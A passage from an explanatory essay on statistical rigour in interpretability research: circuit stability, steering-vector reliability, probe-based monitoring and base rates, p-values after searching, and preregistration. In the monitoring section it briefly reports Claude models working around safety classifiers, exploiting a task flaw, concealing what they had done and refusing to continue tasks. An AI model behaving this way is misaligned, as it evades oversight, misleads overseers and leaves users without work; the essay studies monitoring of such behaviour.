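Circuits were more stable when the team generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But these averages are hard to compare. On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs with bootstrapped data, but on only 15% with newly generated data. Resampling alone shouldn't change the average error that much, so the original and new datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size or content. The paraphrasing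 average also leaves out the subject–verb agreement task.

The researcher's choices mattered at least as much as the data. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task, changing how scores were averaged and which replacement values were used produced circuits whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.086. Varying all the choices at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for the same task. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

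Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. Only the combination with a single edge reaches 0.8 in the table. They call the threshold tentative and want wider discussion before anyone adopts it. A fixed threshold seems unlikely to suit circuits of every size, and a biased method could pass the test by finding the same wrong circuit every time.

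The paper lists several other limits. All its circuits came from edge attribution patching and its variants. The three tasks follow fairly simple rules, so circuits for less structured reasoning may behave differently. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of important edges when minor ones change. Instability doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because some of the instability may come from approximation error or too little data.

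Even a stable circuit would describe an average over inputs. More data can stabilize the list of edges, but each edge's effect will still vary between inputs, so a researcher who wants to explain one answer has to measure the effects on that input.

### Steering a single prompt

Most studies of steering report the average effect of adding a direction to a model's activations. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on individual prompts across 40 datasets. The effect varied widely, and some prompts were "anti-steerable", meaning that steering pushed the answer away from the intended behaviour. Part of the variation came from what the paper calls steerability bias, in which a model is easier to steer towards answers with some irrelevant property, such as a particular position among the options.

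Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed this up on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. They built each steering vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 other prompts. Steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative on about a third of all prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), used the same model and datasets to compare seven styles of prompt for building the vector. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them.

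A paper could correctly report a tiny p-value for a vector's average effect even if the vector will push one in three new prompts the wrong way. If the effects are roughly normal and a third of them are negative, their mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 prompts, that mean is nearly ten standard errors from zero. However, this failure rate counts even tiny shifts in the wrong direction, and most shifts may be too small to change the model's answer.

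Two properties of the training data predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is directional agreement, which is how closely the individual training examples align with the steering vector. Each example gives the difference between activations with and without the behaviour, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither example well. The second property is how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Datasets with high agreement and clear separation had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

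*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor, which requires no training. It applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer and checks how often the most likely token is already the right answer. Billa tested this on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. Across five models, a concept's highest accuracy at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. With 24 concepts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.70 to 0.94. In Llama-8B, the continent concept had a peak accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, accuracy stayed below 0.05 and steering did almost nothing.

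The prediction worked only when the concepts shared a format. Across families of prompts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. This limits the prediction's use for the mixed concepts that people want to steer in practice.

All these predictors apply to a dataset or a concept. A developer can use them to predict that a vector for one behaviour will be more reliable than a vector for another, but not to predict which prompts will go wrong. The average effect doesn't show this either. A rise of 0.40 in the average probability of an answer could mean that the probability rose by 0.40 on every prompt, or that it went from 0 to 1 on 40% of prompts and didn't change on the rest. To predict failures on single prompts, researchers would have to relate properties of each prompt to its steering effect within a dataset and check the result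 on new prompts. Until then, the most useful number is the share of held-out prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. If that share is a third of 500 independent prompts, its 95% interval is 29% to 37%.

### One network is a sample of one

A random seed sets a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training texts, so two networks with the same design and data can end up different inside. If a researcher examines one network and finds a mechanism in it, the 95% interval for the share of similar networks that have the mechanism runs from 3% to 100%. The interval narrows to between 66% and 100% if she finds it in nine networks out of nine.

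Trott, who described work on a single model as idiographic, also asks what it would mean for two networks to have the same mechanism. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "head 3 in layer 4" can't be the answer. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- functional, when components do the same job
- developmental, when they appear at the same point in training
- positional, when they lie at a similar depth
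- relational, when they connect to other components in the same way
- configurational, when they occupy similar regions of weight or activation space

Trott considers only the first necessary for calling two mechanisms the same, but the others allow more specific claims. An induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, is a good candidate for generalisation because it matches across models in several of these ways.

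Trott tried the scheme on a simpler component, heads that attend mainly to the previous token. The study covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The layer they formed in was much less consistent. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A finding about when such heads form is therefore more likely to carry over to a new seed than a finding about which layer they form in.

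The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate highly. The fact that the curves rose at nearly the same time is better evidence. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, and the seeds all share the same design and training text.

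Trott argues that generalising across models will still be necessary even if automated tools can soon analyse every new model directly, because researchers will need a theory to determine which of the resulting differences matter. Generalising is difficult, though, because the available models are not a random sample of possible ones. Companies build them for their own purposes and rarely release versions trained from different random seeds, so even a result that holds in ten public models may reflect what those models have in common.

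Some findings transfer between separately trained models. In Billa's study, accuracy measured in Gemma-2-2B predicted which concepts could be steered in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Developers could therefore screen concepts on a small model first.

### Emotion probes in other Claude models

The emotion study covered one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that the model preferred activities that activated positive emotion vectors. Anthropic later ran a related test on four other Claude models and described it in the April 2026 system card (a report of tests published with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, most of them based on real use, and Anthropic compared the resulting Elo scores with emotion-probe activations.

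Arousal correlated with preference in all four models, at 0.35 to 0.43. The correlation for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, so preferred tasks went with slightly more pleasant emotions in some models and slightly less pleasant ones in others. With 3,600 independent tasks, each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.03. The tasks are probably not all independent, but even with 360 independent tasks, the difference between −0.14 and 0.22 would be much too large to attribute to chance. The probes with the highest correlations also differed, with "ecstatic" first in Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.62 and "enraged" tied for first in Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.44.

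These results don't contradict the ones for Sonnet 4.5, because both the tasks and the measurement changed. The original 64 activities included large contrasts between pleasant and repugnant ones, and the later test read the probes at the last token before the model's response. The results do show that a claim about valence and preference in "Claude" needs to specify the model and the set of tasks. The wording of the choice also matters, since the top emotion changed from "awestruck" to "desperate" when Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which task was most helpful instead of which it would like to do.

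For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic used a design better suited to predicting the effect of changing one task. It wrote families of tasks that vary a single property, such as difficulty, measured how the model's preference changed within each family, and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole families. Every model tested preferred slightly warm requests to both insulting and overly flattering ones. An average slope can therefore mislead, because making a request warmer can raise or lower its appeal depending on how warm it already is. The analysis included no correlations with emotion probes, so it doesn't settle the question about valence.

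### Deciding about one conversation

Suppose a company wants to use a probe to flag harmful conversations. A correlation between probe scores and harm in a test set is not enough for the company to decide how to handle a conversation with a high score. It also needs the probe's error rates at the chosen threshold (the share of harmful conversations the probe misses and the share of harmless ones it flags) and the base rate (the share of all conversations that are harmful).

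Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless conversations, but average two standard deviations higher for harmful ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the scores correlate with harm at 0.71. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the correlation falls to 0.02, although the probe separates harmful from harmless conversations exactly as well. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations catches 37% of harmful ones. Catching 95% of harmful conversations would require flagging 36% of harmless ones.

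With the 1% threshold, a million conversations would produce these flags:

| Base rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14,900 | 9,600 | 61% |
| 1% | 3,700 | 9,900 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 370 | 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 37 | 10,000 | 0.4% |

The top and bottom rows are realistic. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports that its monitors found mildly negative emotional expression in 4% of cases and strongly negative expression in 0.01% or fewer. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that behaviour such as working around safety classifiers occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Such rates can be too low because they include only what the monitoring caught. The emotional monitoring of Mythos Preview, for example, missed behaviour that several users reported, in which the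 model gave up on tasks and refused to continue.

Whether a 0.4% chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is good enough depends on how the flag is used. Flagged conversations are 37 times as likely to be harmful as conversations in general, so the probe could be a useful first filter before a more careful review. If missing a harmful conversation is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, reviewing is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. Closing a user's account on the same evidence would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because at a base rate of 0.01%, a threshold high enough to make half the flags correct would catch only about one in 3,000 harmful conversations.

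Low error rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a probe flags fewer than 0.01% of harmless conversations, a company needs to test it on about 30,000 independent harmless conversations and get no false alarms. If the probe catches 19 of 20 known harmful conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 75% to nearly 100%. The company also has to measure error rates under the conditions in which it will use the probe. A 1% false-alarm rate per reply becomes 39% per conversation if the probe checks 50 replies and its errors are independent.

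A detection rate for one kind of harm may not apply to another. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out such a difference in the Mythos Preview results. The "desperate" vector became more active before the model exploited a flaw in a task, but in separate tests, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely. A monitor that flagged only negative emotions could catch the first behaviour and miss the second. Peiris suspects that the probes partly track the model's situation, such as running out of options, which people tend to describe in emotional language. Anthropic reported no emotion-probe results for the episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes running the probes on those episodes to see whether emotion-based monitoring can detect concealment.

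## Separating descriptive observations from tested claims

If emotion probes did detect concealment, Anthropic could use them to predict when a model conceals what it has done, but it still wouldn't know whether the emotion vectors helped cause the concealment. Because prediction and causation need different evidence, Méloux and colleagues, in the 2026 ICML version of their dead-salmon paper, want authors to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

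### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example from the danger study | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Scores rose with danger ratings on these prompts | Accurate measurements, plus an interval if the claim covers other prompts of the same kind |
| Predictive | Scores will rank activities by danger in customer-service chats | Success on new items from the setting named in the claim |
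| Causal | Raising the score makes the model warn people more often | An experiment that changes the activation and compares the results |
| Mechanistic | The model decides whether to warn by reading danger from this direction | Experiments that also rule out rival accounts of the same behaviour |

A mechanistic claim is the hardest to support because it is a claim that the network produces its output in one particular way, and other ways may fit the same results. This happened in the tiny network whose two nodes both copied the input.

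Méloux and colleagues use the term "estimand mismatch" for cases where researchers measure one quantity but draw a conclusion about another. For example, they might find that a probe can read a concept from a network and conclude that the network computes that concept.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Its running example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can report that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can report an effect under the tested conditions. They can't conclude that the layer is the only source of refusals, or that the effect will hold for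 new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that worked.

The team holds that counterfactual claims also need a model of which hidden factors stay fixed, and that replacing an activation doesn't provide one. This seems too strict for a deterministic network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But the network might never produce the new value by itself, in which case she would learn little about how the network normally works.

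Whether a claim is causal and whether anyone has tested it are separate questions. A researcher who steers a model with fifty vectors and reports the most effective one has a causal finding that she hasn't tested. If she predicts a correlation and then finds it in new scenarios, she has tested a claim, but not a causal one.

### P-values calculated after looking

Suppose the danger researcher writes twelve scenarios, each with ten prompts that vary in danger. She correlates scores with ratings inside each scenario, and repeats this for all 192 combinations of 32 layers, three token positions and two ways of building the direction. In the best combination, the correlation averages 0.42 and is positive in 11 of the 12 scenarios. A sign test gives p = 0.006.

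That p-value would be correct if she had chosen this combination in advance. But if the 192 combinations were independent and none was related to danger, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would split 11 to 1 or more unevenly. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but 0.006 is not an estimate of it.

A researcher who searches 192 combinations for a correlation could shuffle the ratings within each scenario and repeat the whole search. This would correct for all 192 combinations, but not for choices she didn't record. She may have rewritten a scenario because its prompts seemed odd, or she might have switched to Spearman if the Pearson correlation had been weak. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, defines postdiction as forming or improving a hypothesis after seeing the data, and warns that it leads to overconfidence and more false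 positives. The p-value for a postdiction describes how striking the pattern looks, but it doesn't test the hypothesis, because the hypothesis was chosen to fit the same data.

A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, even when the researcher chose the analysis in advance. A rule of thumb for interpretability work is to collect more data whenever p falls between 0.01 and 0.05, and to aim for 0.001. This rule is based mainly on replication attempts in psychology, where 74% of studies replicated if the main effect had a p-value of 0.005 or less, but only 28% did if it was between 0.005 and 0.05. Papers replicated 33% of the time if more than a third of their significant p-values were above 0.01, and 62% of the time otherwise.

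Those rates come from experiments on people, where selective publication is part of the problem, so they don't predict how many activation studies would replicate. The arithmetic behind the rule applies more generally. If the effect is real, a study with 80% power has about a 59% chance of getting a p-value below 0.01 and a 21% chance of getting one between 0.01 and 0.05. If there is no effect, those chances are 1% and 4%. A p-value below 0.01 is therefore about 59 times as likely with a real effect as without one, compared with only about five times for a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05.

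The extra data have to be new independent units, which for the danger researcher means new scenarios. If she tests at 0.05 after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, she will get a false positive about 19% of the time. Extending only those studies that have already reached 0.05, and then judging them on all the data, doesn't raise the false positive rate. Testing the new scenarios by themselves is cleaner still.

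### Exploring first and testing once

In a two-stage study, the researcher does whatever she likes with the first set of scenarios. She can plot everything, try every layer and change her mind about what the direction means. Before she looks at any activations from the second set, she writes down:

- the direction, saved as a file, with the layer and token position
- the statistic, here the Pearson correlation within each scenario, averaged over scenarios
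- the exclusions, such as any prompt with fewer than five danger ratings
- the independent unit, here the scenario, and the method for the 95% interval
- the result that would count as success, here an interval entirely above zero
- any second analysis, such as repeating the test after allowing for how rare each activity is

She also has to decide how many new scenarios to use. The observed average of 0.42 is probably too high because it was the best of 192 results, so she plans for a true average of half that. If the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.34 across scenarios, 30 new scenarios give her about 90% power to detect it. Ideally someone else would write them, because hers would reflect the kinds of situations she tends to imagine.

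Some recent studies have followed this procedure closely. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors that language models make in mathematics. For each model, the study fixed the data split, the layers, the method for constructing the direction and six predictions with numerical pass marks. It recorded these in git, which keeps a history of changes to files, before calculating any number from the held-out data. It reported every outcome, including the failed predictions.

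*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, went further in its second and third experiments, where its software blocked access to the sealed test data unless the plan was on record and unchanged. The plan for the first experiment was amended once, seven minutes after registration and before any evaluation, and the paper discloses this. A script opened each test set once, and the study now treats all of them as used up. If the danger researcher's test fails and the new scenarios suggest a better direction, she will likewise need a third set of scenarios to test that direction.

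Plans also need a rule for when something goes wrong. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which studies a language model tuned for longevity research, any recorded deviation would turn every confirmatory claim into "descriptive only". One deviation occurred in the fourth study, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules a model retains during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention failed its own validity check, and the paper never counts it as a pass or a failure.

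Suppose the danger researcher runs her test and finds an average correlation of 0.21 across the 30 new scenarios. Here are three ways to report her work:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | Language models encode danger along a single direction, which they use to judge activities (r = 0.42, p = 0.006). |
| Sound description | In twelve scenarios written for this study, one model's projection scores correlated with danger ratings at 0.42 on average, and positively in 11 scenarios. This was the strongest of 192 combinations of layer, token position and direction, so no p-value is given. |
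| Tested claim | An analysis fixed in advance gave an average within-scenario correlation of 0.21 in 30 new scenarios (95% interval 0.08 to 0.34) for the same model. A second planned analysis, which allowed for rarity, gave 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22), so the scores may partly track how unusual an activity is. |

The overclaim generalizes from one model to language models in general and treats a correlation as evidence that the model uses the direction. It also implies that no other direction would work, and it gives a p-value that isn't corrected for the search. The description gives the same correlation of 0.42 but makes clear where it came from. The correlation in the tested claim is half as large, which is a common drop when the original result was chosen as the best of many analyses. Only the tested claim supports a conclusion about scenarios outside the study, and it still doesn't establish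 causation, which would require changing the activations.

### What steering adds

The emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this for preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues divided their 64 activities into two groups of 32. They steered one group by adding an emotion vector to the activations on the words describing each activity, left the other group unsteered, and had the model choose between all the pairs again. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

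The original correlation between the probes and Elo could have come from any difference between activities such as writing poetry and planning an attack. Steering leaves the text of each activity unchanged, so those differences can't produce the change in preferences. General disruption of the model can't easily explain the change either, because the two vectors moved preferences in opposite directions.

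The gap between the groups probably changed by twice as much as these figures. The 64 original scores average exactly 1,500, because any Elo points one activity gains are taken from another. If the new scores also average 1,500, a rise of 212 in the steered half means a fall of 212 in the other half. The gap would then have changed by 424 points for "blissful" and 606 for "hostile". For comparison, the Helpful activities originally scored about 1,400 points more than the Unsafe ones.

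The team repeated the experiment with 35 vectors. Across these vectors, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the emotion probe's original correlation with Elo. If the vectors were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.72 to 0.92. But the team chose them to cover the range from negative to positive correlations, and a wider range raises r. If the chosen vectors were 1.5 times as spread out as all 171, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation across the full set would be about 0.73. The slope would be the same, so the choice of vectors raises doubt only about how closely a typical emotion follows the relation, not about the relation itself.

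The vectors also overlap in meaning. A language model rated how pleasant each emotion word is, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with the probes' correlations with Elo. Much of the pattern may therefore come from one scale from unpleasant to pleasant, rather than from 35 separate emotions. If the vectors carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 0.60 and 0.95. That interval would still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of activities, because every vector acted on the same 32 activities.

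The most useful result may be in the appendix. For "blissful" and "hostile", the correlation between probe and preference was nearly the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Correlations alone would not have shown which layers matter for the choice.

It is less clear how much these vectors affect the model's choices without steering. The steering strength was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer. Natural variation is probably much smaller. The largest "blissful" value among the 64 activities is 0.038. If these values are cosine similarities, as they are in another of the paper's tests, steering added about 13 times the largest amount that occurred naturally.

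At that strength, the model also began to lose track of what the activity was. When the team steered with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked for a description of defrauding elderly people, the model still named the fraud but called it delightful. At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Part of the rise in Elo may therefore come from the model misreading the activity rather than liking it more. The team recognises that strong steering can confuse the model, and also measured preferences at other strengths for these two vectors.

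Joshi and colleagues describe a steering vector as a "control handle". It changes behaviour, but it may combine several concepts or act through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers could test whether small natural differences in the "blissful" direction affect ordinary choices by removing that component from the activations and checking whether preferences change. They could also add amounts no larger than those that occur naturally.

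### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often claims in interpretability papers are worded more strongly than the methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and placed the method and wording of each on Pearl's ladder. Probing counted as association, and steering or replacing activations counted as intervention. Words such as "mediates" counted as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

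Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with an interval of about 44% to 63% from resampling whole papers. The mean gap rate was 0.64 for the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 0.35 for the seven on applied work, such as probes for monitoring deployed systems. Typically, a paper with a gap reported that replacing activations changed behaviour, then referred to "the circuit" as though there could be only one.

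The difference in rates between the two kinds of paper is uncertain. If the rates within each kind had a standard deviation of 0.35 from paper to paper, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.62, which includes zero. The papers also weren't a random sample.

The ratings also depend on which model makes them. The team had seven language models repeat the classification, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt instead of in an interactive session. The team had set a minimum for agreement of 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ratings of methods reached 0.66, but ratings of wording reached only 0.56. Agreement between language models is limited evidence because they learned from much the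 same literature. People wrote the definitions and reviewed the worked examples, and 84% of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction.

The paper's coding rules classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist's standard, a probing study that uses the word has no gap.

Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Their method took wording at face value, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if the authors only meant the circuit they had found. One paper they used to calibrate the ratings claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods don't support a claim that strong, but several groups have replicated its findings. The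 study measures what a reader could wrongly conclude from a sentence, which matters when policymakers read only the abstract.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold before an experimental result can single out a cause. For example, replacing an activation identifies the pathway a network normally uses, but only if the replacement doesn't switch on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that a replacement can do this, and that the dormant pathway can then produce the expected change in behaviour.

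In the first audit, one person coded ten prominent papers. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold. Another three did so in part. The remaining two clearly separated the validation score from the causal claim, and both studied how interpretability methods fail.

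In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and 19 to 26 papers substituted scores for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement. Lin and Liu read the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules would have the same effect. The smaller, ten-paper audit is better evidence that papers lack these sections. Even if its papers had been a random sample, though, finding none in ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

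### Preregistration, disclosure and shared guidelines

Preregistration means recording a study's plan publicly, or at least verifiably, before seeing the data that will determine its result. *Reproducibility* recommends it for AI research, where conferences and journals don't require it. According to the paper, preregistration in other fields can make projects longer and more stressful, but researchers who have considered these drawbacks generally still recommend it.

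Lin and Liu instead propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions, test at least one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Preregistration wouldn't achieve this, because a researcher can plan a test perfectly and still misinterpret a positive result. A list of assumptions, though, doesn't show how many layers the researcher tried.

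*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to develop shared guidelines on an open platform, where researchers could also post replications, criticisms and negative results. It cites two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs algebraic operations. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly. Common guidelines might have exposed the difference sooner. The platform depends on active users, whom Lan and colleagues say they have yet to recruit.

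Some researchers object that formal plans would stifle the exploration that produces new ideas. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework for this reason, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that preregistration only requires researchers to label exploration as such. That answer is sound as long as reviewers accept exploratory papers. Otherwise, researchers will have a reason to present exploration as a test, which preregistration is supposed to prevent. The same paper also points out that a plan can commit to any kind of analysis, in response to the complaint that preregistration favours hypothesis tests over estimates. The danger researcher could register an interval for a correlation without a p-value.

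*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, against the objection that new data are now too cheap for it to matter. In studies of people, each attempt costs enough to discourage researchers from trying many versions, but an experiment on a language model may cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. If there is no real effect, twenty independent attempts at the 0.05 level give a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

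A dated plan can't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the new scenarios in private, and with a public model nothing would stop her. But anyone else can also write 30 scenarios and test the same direction on the same model. Such a replication is better evidence than her own preregistered test because it also varies the choice of scenarios. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose activations only Anthropic can record, so preregistration matters more for such models.

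Researchers can also follow rules mechanically. Lin and Liu worry that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. Strict rules also have drawbacks. Under the rule in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, any recorded deviation removes the verdict from every claim, even if it affects only one.

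A preregistered prediction is weak evidence if it was almost certain to succeed. The danger researcher could preregister that scores will be higher for bomb disposal than for reading a novel, but would learn nothing when the prediction passed. *Natural Ungrokking* listed in advance the results that would count decisively against its hypotheses, and two of the seven that applied occurred. Failures like these are a good sign that a plan tested the claims seriously.
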